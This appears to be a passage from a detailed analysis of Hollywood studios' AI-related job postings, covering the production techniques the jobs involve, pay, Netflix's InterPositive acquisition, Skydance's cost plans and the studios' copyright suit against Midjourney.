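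The business units would have to match as well. Paramount and Warner Bros. were separate companies at the time of the survey but merged in October 2026, so a June 2027 count would have to either separate their film businesses within the merged company or combine them in both years. Counting in the same month would reduce the effect of seasonal hiring, and several counts a year would be better than one.

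The survey's 250 postings are a small number for measuring change. If a second survey also found 250, and they behaved like a random sample, at least 46 (18.4%) would have to be AI-linked for an increase to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For a significant decrease, the count would have to be 17 or fewer (6.8%). A change to any count from 18 to 45 could plausibly be due to chance.

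A researcher might not have to wait until 2027. The AI Index's charts of Lightcast's US data go back to 2010, so Lightcast evidently keeps information on old postings. If its records identify the employer and the business unit, a researcher with access could take the seven studios' film postings from June 2023 and June 2026 and classify the postings in random order with the dates hidden.

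## The work the postings describe

The AI-linked postings cover research, production workflows, model-building, business analysis and security. Disney, Netflix and Amazon advertised for people to use AI in making films, according to the Los Angeles Times. The postings at Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros. and Sony suggested that those studios use AI in marketing, distribution and audience analytics.

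Disney's own advertisements account for most of its "ten or so" AI jobs. In the first half of 2026 it advertised for two researchers at Pixar, two audio specialists at Skywalker Sound, a production technologist and three content-security staff. The newspaper also mentioned two or more effects supervisors, which brings the total to at least ten. Some of these advertisements may have closed by late June, so the match could be partly coincidence.

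### Research

Pixar's *Research Scientist* (2026) advertises a research job in "computer graphics and AI" for Pixar and Disney films. Applicants need a doctorate, at least two years of research after it, and a record of publishing in leading journals and conferences. Pixar's *Senior Research Scientist* (2026) requires at least seven years of research after the doctorate. Both researchers would design algorithms, write prototype software and work with artists on problems that come up during production.

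Grain is a typical problem in computer animation, though Pixar doesn't name the problems it means. Software makes each frame by simulating the paths that light takes between lamps, objects and the camera, and it can follow only a sample of them. With too few paths, neighbouring pixels come out randomly brighter or darker. The grain shrinks with the square root of the number of paths, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as much computing. Researchers can instead train a model on grainy and clean versions of the same frames, then use it to clean up new frames rendered quickly with few paths. Nobody types a prompt, and the film should look the same as it would with the slower method.

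Disney also has a separate laboratory, Disney Research, for its film and television businesses. Its *Research Scientist* would work on production problems that "have no market solutions" and turn the results into tools the studios can use.

### Production workflows

A generative workflow is a repeatable series of production steps in which generative AI does part of the work. The hard part is making it repeatable. An artist can get one good picture from an image generator by trying fifty times, but a film may need the same sky in forty shots, and the director may then ask for slightly darker clouds in all of them.

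The newspaper quoted from Netflix's posting for a *Manager, Generative Workflows*, who would advise productions in the United States and Canada. The manager would look for places where generative AI might help, such as rough previews of scenes, painted backgrounds and temporary voices, and compare generative AI with the traditional method on quality, schedule and risk. The manager would then build prototypes and write guides for other productions. Netflix also wants the manager to identify where generative AI doesn't help.

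Walt Disney Studios' *Production Innovation Technologist (PH)* (2026) describes an equivalent but more hands-on job, in which the technologist would adapt models, build workflows around them and deliver finished shots. Applicants need at least seven years of senior experience in compositing, which means combining separately made images into one shot. Disney describes the job as a "project hire", so it is one of the few in the survey that resemble ordinary film work.

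At Amazon MGM Studios, the principal AI executive would choose tools rather than build them. The duties include finding promising suppliers, making the business case for their products, setting standards and measuring the results. Amazon has also advertised for an AI/VFX R&D lead. According to Amazon MGM Studios, the lead would compare the quality of AI tools, sometimes before the studio has approved a film, and train production staff to use them.

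The effects supervisors at Industrial Light & Magic fit this group only loosely, because exploring AI is a small part of one of their many duties.

### Replacing a background, step by step

Suppose the crew of the film about the lighthouse keeper shoots four seconds of her walking along a cliff, with a car park behind her. The director wants open sea instead. Effects artists call the original footage the plate, and at 24 frames a second it consists of 96 frames. One workflow could go like this:

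1. A technician turns the plate into 96 still images and checks their size, order and colour.
2. A machine-learning model traces the keeper in every frame. This produces a mask, a black-and-white image that marks which parts of the frame to replace. An artist corrects it where the wind has blown her hair.
3. Another model estimates how far each part of the scene is from the camera. The team uses this to make the new coast shift correctly as the camera moves.
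4. An image generator produces several views of the sea from a written description and a reference painting. The director picks one.
5. A video model turns the chosen picture into 96 frames of moving water, using the masks and distances as guides. The technician runs it several times with different seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random speckle the model starts from, so anyone with the same seed, model and settings can normally recreate the result.
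6. The technician looks for flicker, shifts in colour, and places where the sea shows through the keeper's coat, and reruns the shot if necessary.
7. A compositor puts the filmed keeper over the generated sea, matches the light and film grain, and adds some spray.
8. The visual effects supervisor and the director approve the shot or send it back with notes.

If they ask for darker clouds, the technician can return to step 5 with the recorded seed and a changed description. The new run may also alter some of the waves, which is one reason the compositor keeps the layers separate. The keeper doesn't change, because she comes from the plate.

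Much of this appears in Netflix's *Inference Specialist, Creative Technology* (2026), a 16 June advertisement for a job at InterPositive, Ben Affleck's former start-up. "Inference" means running a model after training. The specialist would prepare masks and prompts, run the models, find out why a run failed, check the output and offer artists several versions to compare. Netflix has also advertised for a compositor to do the seventh step, combining generated images with computer graphics and other material.

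A film with hundreds of such shots also needs software to move the files around. Netflix's *Pipeline Developer, Creative Technology* would connect InterPositive's models to the programs artists use for compositing and tracking shots, and keep colours consistent between the models and those programs. Cinema cameras record a wider range of brightness than ordinary video, and a model that works with ordinary video can lose detail in a bright sky. The compositor would then have trouble matching the new sky to the plate.

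These are probably the two senior InterPositive jobs that the newspaper found. The team builds its own models, but neither job is mainly about training them. One person would run the models and the other would connect them to everything else.

### Buying, adapting or building a model

A studio usually has little reason to build a tool it can buy. Many effects companies need to trace outlines, for example, so a supplier can spread the cost of good tracing software among them. Netflix expects its workflows manager to know several outside products, including the video generators Runway and Veo 3. The manager would also help decide when Netflix should invest in its own tools instead of working with a supplier.

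Adapting an existing model makes more sense when a film needs something particular. A general image generator can draw a lighthouse, but it will tend to draw a different one each time. Disney wants its production technologist to know LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way to correct this. A model stores its internal numbers in large grids. Retraining a grid *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns would mean adjusting about 16.8 million numbers. With LoRA, engineers leave *W* as it is and add the product of two much thinner grids:

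*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as the original grid. The engineers train only *B* and *A*, perhaps on a few dozen pictures of the film's lighthouse. They can later remove the addition and use the same underlying model for another film.

Whether it is cheaper to adapt a model or pay a supplier depends on how often the studio will use the model. Suppose a supplier charges $500 a shot, while adapting a model costs $200,000 at the start and $100 a shot after that. The adapted model becomes cheaper after 500 shots, so it might be worthwhile for a film with 2,000 effects shots, but not for one with 60. A studio may also not want to send an unreleased film to a supplier's computers, though it can sometimes avoid this by running the supplier's software on its own machines.

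Netflix has also advertised for the most expensive choice, training a large model from scratch. Its *Creative Tech Researcher 4* would develop "foundational video generation models" on the team that came from InterPositive, at a salary of $300,000 to $537,000. This is slightly at odds with InterPositive's reputation for avoiding prompt-based video generation. But the researcher would also work on video editing, and a model that fills in a missing shot has to generate video even without a written prompt.

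### Separating voices from a soundtrack

The postings that most clearly involve building custom models are for sound work. Lucasfilm's *Sr Staff R&D Engineer* (2026) advertises a job at Skywalker Sound developing models for voice transfer, audio generation and source separation, which includes isolating voices from a mixed recording. Lucasfilm's *Staff Data Engineer (Audio/ML)* (2026) advertises a job collecting, cleaning and labeling the recordings that Skywalker's researchers use to train these models. Lucasfilm would hardly need the second job if it only bought finished tools.

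The engineering job isn't new, however. Lucasfilm's *Sr Staff R&D Engineer* (2025), from August 2025, has almost the same text, with pay about 2% lower. Lucasfilm was still advertising the job in August 2026, under the same job number as in April. Either the company took more than a year to fill it or it wanted more than one engineer. Either way, long-running postings like this one are overrepresented in a count of open jobs.

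Separation is hard because a finished soundtrack adds dialogue, music and effects together. At any instant the recording is a single value, and nobody can work out three values from their sum alone. But the sounds differ in pitch and in how they change over time. So software can divide the recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measure how strong each slice is at each pitch. In the resulting grid, the keeper's voice and the rumble of the sea mostly occupy different cells.

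A model then estimates how much of each cell belongs to the voice. If the estimate is 0.8, the software puts 80% of that cell in the dialogue track and leaves the rest for the other tracks. It then converts each grid back into sound. Bouchard, who makes videos explaining AI research, describes this step in a system that separates speech, music and effects. Engineers can create training examples by mixing clean recordings, which then serve as the correct answers to compare with the model's output.

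Dubbing requires the original music and effects without the original voices. On a new film, sound editors usually keep music, effects and dialogue on separate tracks, known as stems, so they have little to separate. The technique is more useful for an old film whose stems no longer exist, or for footsteps and slamming doors that a microphone picked up along with the dialogue.

Studios can already buy this kind of software. One supplier, AudioShake, has trained models to separate film audio as well as music and podcasts, according to *Breaking the sound barrier*, an article from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS. Skywalker's advertisements suggest some reasons for Lucasfilm to build its own. The company wants models that suit formats such as Dolby Atmos, which places sounds around and above the audience. It also wants to tune the models for individual users and carry those settings from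 one project to the next.

### Transferring a voice

Voice transfer means applying one speaker's tone and pitch to other recorded speech. Suppose a Spanish actor dubs the lighthouse keeper. The actor performs each line as usual, and a model extracts the words, timing and emphasis from the recording. Another part of the system uses recordings of the original star to produce a list of numbers representing the qualities that make her voice recognisable. A third part combines the two into a new grid of pitches, and a program called a vocoder turns the grid into sound. Spanish audiences would hear something like the star's voice, but the pauses and most of the acting would be the Spanish actor's.

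Text-to-speech software, by contrast, can produce a line from a script without anyone performing it.

A studio needs voice transfer for dubbing only if it wants the star to sound like herself in every language, since audiences have long been used to hearing local actors voice foreign stars. Voice transfer could also fix a line in the original English version if the star were unavailable to re-record it.

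Skywalker Sound already handles foreign-language versions on a large scale. MovieLabs' *Skywalker Keeps the Humanity in Automated Soundtrack Mastering* describes the company's system for automatically producing language audio packages, and says a major film or episode can need as many as 765 of them. Films are dubbed into far fewer languages than that, so most of the total presumably comes from repeating each language in several sound formats. Lucasfilm's advertisements don't mention dubbing by name, so the newspaper may have inferred the connection or found it in a different posting.

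### Marketing, distribution and classification

The Los Angeles Times gave much less detail about Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros. and Sony. It named three areas of business but gave no job titles, duties or pay for any of the four studios.

In audience analytics, a studio might train a model on past releases to predict who will buy tickets for the lighthouse film. The model could use the genre, the cast, early views of the trailer and sales of similar films. Marketing staff could then show the storm to people who like disaster films and the quieter scenes to people who like dramas. In distribution, a similar model might estimate sales at each cinema, helping the studio decide where to open the film and on how many screens. Analysts did this work with ordinary statistics long before generative AI, so the jobs may involve nothing that viewers or actors would recognise as AI.

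Netflix, which also has creative AI jobs, describes similar work in more detail. Its *Machine Learning Scientist (L4/5)* would develop models that help the company's designers produce and adapt promotional material for its titles.

Amazon's classification job is unusual because it involves a large language model but no writing. Such a model could read a film's subtitles and a list of categories, then label the film "drama" or flag a scene of drowning. Even a good model's labels would need checking, since one that labelled 95% of a 4,000-film catalogue correctly would mislabel 200 films. Netflix's *AI Product Manager Catalog and Content Understanding* describes a comparable job that includes developing tools for people to review and correct what the AI produces.

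### Content security

Disney's three content-security jobs involve techniques such as encryption, which makes a stolen file unreadable without a key, and watermarking. One way to watermark a film is to make two versions of each of 20 short segments, with differences too slight for a viewer to notice. This gives 2²⁰ possible combinations, or just over a million. Each recipient gets a different one, so the studio can use the combination in a leaked copy to identify who received it.

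AI makes this work harder. For example, if an editor wants to try an AI tool that sends footage to another company's computers, a security engineer has to find out who can see the footage there and whether the company keeps it. Disney mentions assessing AI tools in its advertisement for a staff engineer and wants the team's director to produce guidance on securing them.

The newspaper said studios were recruiting teams to defend their intellectual property against unauthorised AI use, which only partly fits these three advertisements. None of them mentions stopping AI companies from training models on Disney's films. Disney's advertisement for a senior engineer comes closest. It mentions AI-based reviews, which could mean checking how AI tools use Disney's material or using AI to do the checking. Much of the work seems to be making AI safe for Disney's own staff to use.

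### Pay and experience

| Job | Kind of work | Salary range | Minimum experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientist, Pixar | Research | $162,945–$210,870 | Doctorate and 2 years |
| Senior research scientist, Pixar | Research | $219,980–$284,680 | Doctorate and 7 years |
| Manager, generative workflows, Netflix | Workflows | $224,000–$365,000 | 15 years |
| Production innovation technologist, Disney | Workflows | $158,800–$205,400 | 7 years |
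| Principal AI executive, Amazon MGM | Workflows | $139,500–$244,100 | 5 years |
| Senior staff R&D engineer, Skywalker Sound | Models | $206,400–$276,700 | 5 years |
| Staff data engineer, Skywalker Sound | Models | $170,500–$228,600 | 8 years |
| Inference specialist, InterPositive | Models | $165,000–$265,000 | 4 years |
| Pipeline developer, InterPositive | Models | $165,000–$265,000 | 6 years |
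| Senior content security engineer, Disney | Security | $129,300–$158,000 | 5 years |
| Staff content security engineer, Disney | Security | $141,900–$170,000 | 7 years |
| Director, content security engineering, Disney | Security | $188,400–$252,600 | 12 years in management |

None of these jobs is entry-level. The salaries aren't fully comparable, because Netflix generally pays no bonuses, while Disney may add a bonus or long-term incentives and Amazon adds shares and a signing payment. The top of Amazon's salary range is $120,900 below the top of the range for Netflix's workflows manager, but the difference in total pay could be much smaller.

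### No postings for script-writing AI or AI actors

The Los Angeles Times reported that none of the jobs in its survey was for creating AI actors or AI that writes scripts. This is some evidence that the studios weren't building either, but its strength depends on how likely such a project was to have a recognisable posting in late June. Suppose someone thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance that a studio was working on AI actors, and a 30% chance that such a studio would have a recognisable posting up. Finding none should lower the 20% only to about 15%. If the chance of a posting were 90% instead, the estimate should fall to about 2%.

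Job postings seem unlikely to reveal that a studio is using AI to write scripts. General-purpose chatbots can already draft a scene, so the studio wouldn't need to hire an engineer to build a tool for it. Amazon's AI executive would also work with the heads of several departments, including creative development, where staff choose scripts and order rewrites. The advertisement doesn't mention generating scripts, but the job could involve AI tools for reading, summarising or revising them.

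AI actors would probably take more specialised work, so the absence of postings is more informative. Even so, some of the technology in the survey could copy a performer. If Skywalker's engineers can give a Spanish actor's lines the voice of an English-speaking star, they can do the same with lines that the star never agreed to. That would be a digital replica of her voice, although a person would still have performed the words. The technique isn't rare. By 2019 an anonymous developer had made a tool for cloning the voices of cartoon and video game characters, according to *Voices for the Voiceless*. Netflix's workflows manager would also work with commercial voice software, though the advertisement mentions only temporary voice-overs, which editors normally replace before a film is finished.

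In July, Disney advertised for a FaceSwap supervisor to manage face-swapping artists and work with an existing global group. Industrial Light & Magic was therefore almost certainly doing this work in late June, whether or not it had a vacancy then. Face swapping usually starts with footage of a real person, such as a stunt double, and puts someone else's face on them. That can produce a digital replica, but not a synthetic performer, which is an AI-made character that doesn't copy any particular person.

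Amazon has gone further towards films in which generative AI produces much of the picture. Amazon MGM Studios advertised for a *Principal, Creative Exec, AI STUDIO*, who would set the standard for "GenAI live-action projects", including the quality of the final images. The newspaper's article doesn't mention this job. Such a project could put real actors in generated settings, as in the cliff shot, or generate some of the people too.

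## What job postings show about AI use in films

Bryn Mooser, chief executive of the AI film studio Asteria, told the Los Angeles Times that the postings show "adoption is already happening". Adoption is happening at Netflix, though the best evidence is a letter it sent shareholders in July 2026, not its job postings. At the other studios, the postings are weaker evidence than Mooser suggested, because a studio that advertises an AI job may never use AI in a film, and other films may use AI without any job being advertised.

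### From a job posting to a released film

A studio's "adoption" of AI could mean that it has advertised a job, filled it, tried an AI tool on a production, or released a film containing the tool's work. The survey covers only the advertising. The newspaper didn't report whether the studios had filled any of the 30 jobs, which would have been hard to find out because studios remove a posting from their careers sites whether they have hired someone or given up.

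Some postings never lead to a hire. Job seekers call an advertisement with no real vacancy behind it a ghost job. Disney's Vancouver advertisement for an effects supervisor comes close, although Disney told applicants it was only collecting résumés. Other vacancies are real but stay empty because the budget disappears or few people can do the work. This may be true of the engineering job at Skywalker Sound, which Lucasfilm was still advertising a year after first posting it.

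The survey may also overrepresent jobs that go unfilled, because any count of open jobs overrepresents postings that stay up longer. For example, if studios filled 80% of their vacancies and took those postings down after 30 days, but left the other 20% up for 120 days before giving up, half the postings online on a typical day would be for jobs that are never filled. Nobody has published the real figures for the studios.

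Hiring someone to work on AI may not lead to a tool that anyone uses. Netflix wants its generative workflows manager to find out where generative AI helps and where it doesn't, so some of the manager's trials will probably end with a decision to keep the old method. Even if a trial succeeds, audiences may never see the results, because the director can reject the shot, the editor can cut the scene, or the studio can shelve the film. By March 2026, the director David Fincher had used InterPositive's tools on a film with Brad Pitt that had not yet been released, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Stocktwits' *Netflix To Reportedly Pay Up To $600M For Ben Affleck’s InterPositive*.

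In a hypothetical example, if studios fill 80% of their AI postings, 75% of the people they hire try a tool on a production, and half of those trials end up in a released film, a single posting has a 30% chance of leading to AI in a film (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5). With ten postings, the chance that at least one does is about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

Disney had about ten AI jobs, but they support Mooser less than this calculation suggests. Three of them were in content security, which wouldn't put AI on the screen even if the work succeeded completely. The calculation also treats the postings as independent, when a single decision can affect all of them. If there is a one-in-four chance that a studio's lawyers will keep AI-generated images out of its finished films, the 97% probability falls to at most 75%, however many people the studio hires.

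The word "already" is also a problem, because a posting is usually evidence of planned use. Someone who applied for a job in June 2026 and started in September would mostly work on films that open in 2027 or later.

Postings for a team that is already at work are good evidence of current work, even if nobody gets the job. Netflix's inference specialist, for example, would join the former InterPositive team, and Disney's FaceSwap supervisor would join an existing global group. Netflix's workflows manager is a less clear case because the job was new. Netflix told applicants that the industry was "flooded with speculative GenAI roadmaps" and that few were "battle-tested in production". The company was presumably hinting that its own plans were further along, but it was also saying that most of the industry hadn't got past planning.

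### AI use that needs no job posting

A studio with no AI job postings may still be using AI through outside effects companies, which do their own hiring, or through its existing staff. For example, a compositor who has been at a studio for ten years could start using software like ComfyUI's, which helps studios manage different AI tools, without the studio advertising a job.

The Los Angeles Times found that Paramount's AI-linked postings pointed to marketing, distribution and audience analytics, not to film-making. Yet by November 2026 Paramount's owner, Skydance, had already developed its own AI tools, which chief executive David Ellison expected to speed up production, according to AGI's *L'IA cambierà il cinema più della CGI* (2026). Skydance may have built them with engineers it already employed, or advertised the jobs at another time or through a part of the business that the newspaper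 left out. In any of these cases, a count of film-studio postings in late June would have missed the work.

A studio can also buy a whole company, as Netflix did.

### Netflix's purchase of InterPositive

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Netflix (2026) recorded a company acquisition completed in March for about $587 million in cash, but didn't name the company. TheWrap's *Netflix Paid $587 Million in Cash for Ben Affleck's AI Startup InterPositive* (2026) identified it as InterPositive in July, after Netflix repeated the sentence about the acquisition in a later filing. The price is consistent with Bloomberg's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million for Ben Affleck’s AI* (2026), which cited unnamed people familiar with the deal. They put the cash price below $600 million and said the owners would earn more if InterPositive met certain targets.

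If the two InterPositive jobs in the survey were the inference specialist and the pipeline developer, their salaries would total at most $530,000 a year, less than a thousandth of what Netflix paid for the company. They add as much to a count of postings as two effects supervisor jobs that mention AI only in passing. InterPositive's other engineers and researchers joined Netflix through the purchase, so a count of vacancies would not include them.

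InterPositive's tools can correct lighting, fill in missing shots, reframe existing shots and change backgrounds. According to TheWrap, the model trains only on a production's dailies, the raw footage from each day's filming. If a crew filming at a lighthouse forgot to shoot the keeper's hand on the door, the model could learn from the rest of the footage how the door, the lamp and the lens looked that day and produce a matching shot.

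Affleck gave a slightly different account of how the company began in Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, where he described filming a dataset on a soundstage and using it to develop the first model. Both accounts could be accurate if the company trains a general model on its own footage and then adapts it to each film's dailies. Affleck also said the datasets and models concentrated on film-making techniques "rather than performances". He was the seller and was speaking in the announcement of the sale, but his description fits the uses Netflix has since made public.

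Netflix's $587 million purchase of AI tools is strong evidence that the company intends to use AI in production, but it doesn't show that any particular film has used the tools.

### The 300 Netflix titles

The best evidence of actual use is in Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026). Netflix told shareholders that its creative partners had used generative AI workflows in roughly 300 of its titles in 2026, from early concepts to final delivery but most heavily in post-production, the work done after filming. Unlike a job posting, the letter describes work already done, and a listed company takes a legal risk if it misleads its shareholders.

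Netflix didn't say how many titles it was working on in total, so the 300 can't be expressed as a percentage. It also didn't separate films from series. The 300 may include titles that were still in production in July, because Netflix counted titles in which people had used the tools, rather than released titles.

Netflix also did not say how much AI a title needed to count toward the total. According to Fortune (2026), Netflix made 17 minutes of one documentary with AI, in half the time and at half the cost. Those 17 minutes are 255 times as long as the four-second shot of the lighthouse keeper on the cliff, but the documentary and the lighthouse film would each count as one title.

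InterPositive probably accounts for only some of the 300, because Netflix had owned the company for about four months. Netflix also has an in-house effects unit, Eyeline, and uses tools from outside suppliers. There is no sign of a newer count. TheWrap's *Netflix Warns of Disappointing Q4 Revenue As Growth Questions Remain* (2026) gave the same figure in October, in almost the same words as the July letter.

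Netflix named three of the titles: *Glory*, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* and *The American Experiment*. *Netflix Used Generative AI in Almost 300 Titles* (Bland, 2026) describes *Glory* as an Indian thriller about boxers and revenge, and *Brasil 70* as a Brazilian series. Girish Balakrishnan, Netflix's senior director of creative innovation, said at a festival run by Runway, which makes an AI video generator, that AI created football fans in *Brasil 70* and establishing shots for the fight scenes in *Glory*, the Los Angeles Times reported. An establishing shot tells the audience where a scene takes place, often by showing the outside of a building. The letter also mentioned historical battle sequences, which by elimination are probably in *The American Experiment*.

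All of these details come from Netflix. The company has little reason to falsely claim that its programmes contain AI shots, since some viewers dislike them, so the basic claim is credible. It has more reason to exaggerate the benefits. The comparison for the documentary must rely on an estimate of what the 17 minutes would have cost by traditional methods, since Netflix presumably didn't also make them that way.

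The claim of lower costs is also hard to reconcile with another Netflix claim. Ted Sarandos, its co-chief executive, told analysts that many productions would have left out these shots because they couldn't afford them. If a stadium crowd costs $1 million with traditional effects and $500,000 with AI, a production that would have paid the million saves half of it, but one that would have dropped the scene spends an extra $500,000 to include it. Both may happen across 300 titles, but not for the same shot. Sarandos expected Netflix to put most of its savings into more programmes, according to TheWrap, so its total spending might not fall in either case.

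### Amazon's AI series and Innovative Dreams

The Los Angeles Times called Amazon the most aggressive adopter of AI among the studios. In May 2026, Amazon commissioned three AI-animated series through a fund for creators who work with generative AI. It has also financed Innovative Dreams, a production services company in Manhattan Beach, California.

This evidence is less directly connected to finished work than Netflix's. Most of the work on a series happens after it is commissioned, and some commissioned series are never released. "AI animation" is also a broad term. An AI model might only fill in the frames between an artist's main poses, which other artists traditionally draw, or it might generate whole scenes from written descriptions. The newspaper didn't specify which Amazon had paid for. Amazon's investment in Innovative Dreams is even harder to connect to a particular film, because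 a production services company can work for many clients.

Amazon's approach shows how much AI work a survey of studio postings can miss. An outside creator commissioned to make a series finds the animators, and a services company that Amazon finances does its own hiring, so Amazon's careers site might list none of these jobs.

### Whether studios hide their use of AI

Yan told the Los Angeles Times that plenty of studios hire for AI but "never talk about it in public". The newspaper attributed this partly to fear of a backlash from consumers and unions. It also reported that some people in Hollywood compare AI to cosmetic surgery, which everyone knows about but few admit to.

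Mooser and Yan are well placed to know what studios do, but they aren't neutral. Mooser runs a company that makes films with AI, and Yan's company works with studios that use it, so both stand to gain if hesitant studios believe their competitors have already started. Yan also didn't name any of the studios, so nobody can check the claim. The hiring was hardly secret, since the newspaper found the jobs on public websites.

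Executives have also talked about AI openly, particularly to investors. Disney's chief executive, Josh D'Amaro, told investors at the company's third-quarter results that AI helped Disney work "faster and smarter, particularly in areas of pre- and post-production" (Disney, 2026). Netflix disclosed its 300 titles in a public letter.

Ellison went further in November, telling Skydance's investors that AI could be "the biggest creative unlock in modern history", according to GamesRadar+'s *After ousting James Gunn, Skydance boss says AI could become the biggest*. He expected AI to affect films more than computer-generated imagery did in the 1990s. Lang (2026) reported in *Skydance Bets On AI To Help Reduce Its $87 Billion Debt Burden* that Ellison also predicted that "every discipline across the business will use these tools".

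Ellison's example was the first *Terminator* film. AGI reported his estimate that it cost about $4 million to make and that a shot-for-shot copy would now cost $60 million to $70 million. He argued that AI could make budgets more manageable and so encourage studios to take risks on original stories. This was an argument about future films, and Skydance's financial plans are more cautious than his language. The company aims to save at least $6 billion a year within three years. According to Lang, AI has a stated part in two of the areas where it expects to save:

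| Area | Annual saving | Stated role for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate operations | $2.2 billion | Administrative work |
| Technology | $1.4 billion | Coding tools |
| Outside contractors and suppliers | $1.4 billion | None |
| Marketing | $1 billion | None |

Skydance hasn't said how much of the $3.6 billion in the first two rows would come from AI, and merging departments and computer systems would also save money. Ellison indicated that Skydance's forecasts don't yet include savings from AI in film production. Barmack (2026) similarly argued in *David Ellison's AI Plan* in October that the company's debt meant its AI plans would start in the back office. This roughly matches the survey, in which the AI-linked postings at Paramount and Warner Bros. were on the business side.

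Studios say much more about AI in general than about its use in particular films. This is what we would expect if they feared a backlash, since investors like to hear about lower costs, while viewers or unions can object to a specific film. The Los Angeles Times also noted that big stars who don't have to answer to others have been more open. George Lucas, for example, compared rejecting AI to choosing a horse and buggy over a car.

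Studios also have more ordinary reasons to say little about AI. They seldom tell the public which software produced a shot, whether or not it used AI, and they keep business plans private for commercial reasons. On Netflix's April earnings call (Netflix, 2026), finance chief Spencer Neumann said the January forecast had included $275 million for costs related to mergers and acquisitions, some of them connected with InterPositive. Netflix hadn't yet announced that deal in January, but most companies would keep an unfinished purchase private.

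When companies talk to investors, they are tempted instead to exaggerate. Skydance has $87 billion of debt, which gives it good reason to make savings sound close. Netflix's letter came out as its revenue growth was slowing. A vague total such as "roughly 300" can make a company look advanced without drawing complaints about any one title.

### Which uses are public

Netflix named three of roughly 300 titles. It described using AI for crowds, battles and establishing shots, and none of these uses involved changing a leading actor's face or voice. Netflix chose the examples itself, so they may not be typical of the rest.

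Even a stadium full of AI-made football fans could replace background actors whom a production would otherwise have paid. Background actors were at the centre of the 2023 dispute over scanning. If Sarandos is right that productions would have left such scenes out without AI, those actors lost no work. Checking this would require the original budget and shooting plan, which studios don't normally publish. Studios report their use of AI to SAG-AFTRA, but only in confidence.

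The public also knows little about how studios use AI before filming. Netflix includes early concepts and previews in its total without giving examples. Ellison has suggested that AI could test 15 to 20 versions of a film, according to Barmack. If Skydance used AI to test 20 versions of the lighthouse film and then shot one with an ordinary crew, AI could have influenced the whole story without producing any of the footage audiences see.

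## What Hollywood's public fight against AI is against

The Los Angeles Times presented its survey as a look behind the scenes of an industry that fights AI while recruiting people to use it. As an argument, the charge of contradiction has three premises:

1. Hollywood fights AI in public.
2. Hollywood hires people to build and use AI.
3. Anyone who does both is being inconsistent.

The first two statements are both true in a sense, but they use "Hollywood" and "AI" differently. "Hollywood" means actors, writers and the lawyers of a few studios in the first, and seven companies filling staff jobs in the second. The "AI" in the lawsuits is software that produces unlicensed pictures of Darth Vader, while the "AI" in the job postings includes models that predict ticket sales.

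The third premise holds only if "Hollywood" and "AI" keep the same meaning throughout. A publisher that owns a photocopier can still sue a shop for selling photocopies of its novels. And an actor who protests against being scanned doesn't become a hypocrite when Netflix tries to hire a manager for generative workflows.

The charge of hypocrisy holds only if the same company fights and uses the same thing. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney, which sells an AI image and video generator. Of the three, only Disney was advertising for people to use AI in making films. The AI-linked postings at Universal and Warner Bros. were on the business side. Netflix and Amazon advertised creative AI jobs, but they aren't parties to the case.

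The people who object to AI in Hollywood don't all object to the same thing:

| Who objects | Objection | Would permission and payment settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Studios | AI companies use their films and characters without a licence | Mostly |
| Performers | Digital replicas copy their voice or likeness | Often |
| Performers | Synthetic performers take their place | No |
| Writers | AI companies train on their scripts | Partly |
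| Entertainment workers generally | AI may eliminate their jobs | No |

### The case against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in a Los Angeles federal court on 11 June 2025. Warner Bros. filed a similar suit that September, and the court has since combined the two cases. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) compares Midjourney to a "virtual vending machine" for unauthorised copies. A subscriber who types a short request for Darth Vader or the Minions gets a high-quality picture to download.

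The studios say Midjourney infringed their copyrights by copying their works to train its models, and again by producing and displaying pictures of their characters. They also argue that Midjourney is liable for its part in the infringement even if a court decides that its subscribers made those pictures.

The studios suing Midjourney want a court order that would stop it from offering its service without copyright protections, according to the Georgetown Law Tech Institute. They aren't asking the court to ban image generators. In their complaint, they suggest that Midjourney reject requests for their characters and check finished images before subscribers see them. Midjourney already blocks some violence and nudity, so the studios say it could do this easily.

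The complaint lists machine learning for making actors look younger among the studios' technical achievements, along with synchronised sound. When the studios sued, Disney's Horacio Gutierrez said the company was "bullish on the promise of AI technology" but that "piracy is piracy", according to WDWNT's *Disney and Universal 'Can't Have it Both Ways,' AI Company Midjourney Says*. Disney had a legal interest in sounding reasonable, but it publicly supported using AI a year before the Los Angeles Times counted Disney's job postings, so the postings can't be evidence of a secret change of mind.

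Midjourney's main defence is fair use, an exception in US law that allows some copying without permission. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) explains that courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A critic who prints one frame of the lighthouse film in a review has a good case, unlike a website that streams the whole film, because the frame serves a different purpose and nobody would look at it instead of buying a ticket.

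The legal status of training is less clear. In Disney, Universal and Midjourney's *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a court filing that sets out each side's position, Midjourney says it trained on billions of publicly available images to teach its models how words relate to pictures. It argues that this use is "transformative", meaning that it puts the images to a new purpose, and that no real market exists for licensing so much data. James Lorin Silverberg, a lawyer whom Grant interviewed, said the fair use defense had had some success in earlier AI cases, partly because some copyright owners failed to prove harm to their market.

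Midjourney says its users make the images, and that most of the more than one billion made so far have nothing to do with the studios. It says some of the rest are commentary or harmless fan art. It also complains that the studios never used its procedure for reporting specific images.

The studios' claim about generated pictures looks stronger than their claim about training. A court could allow a company to train a model on images of Darth Vader and still bar it from selling pictures of him. The studios seem to have recognized this. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) notes that their lawsuits focus on what the generators produce, while most earlier copyright suits against AI developers focused on training.

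Both claims could still succeed, though. The same three studios have also sued the companies behind Hailuo, a generator run under the name MiniMax. The court in that case let the claims about both training and pictures go ahead, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), but it decided only that the studios' allegations were plausible.

### Midjourney's "both ways" argument

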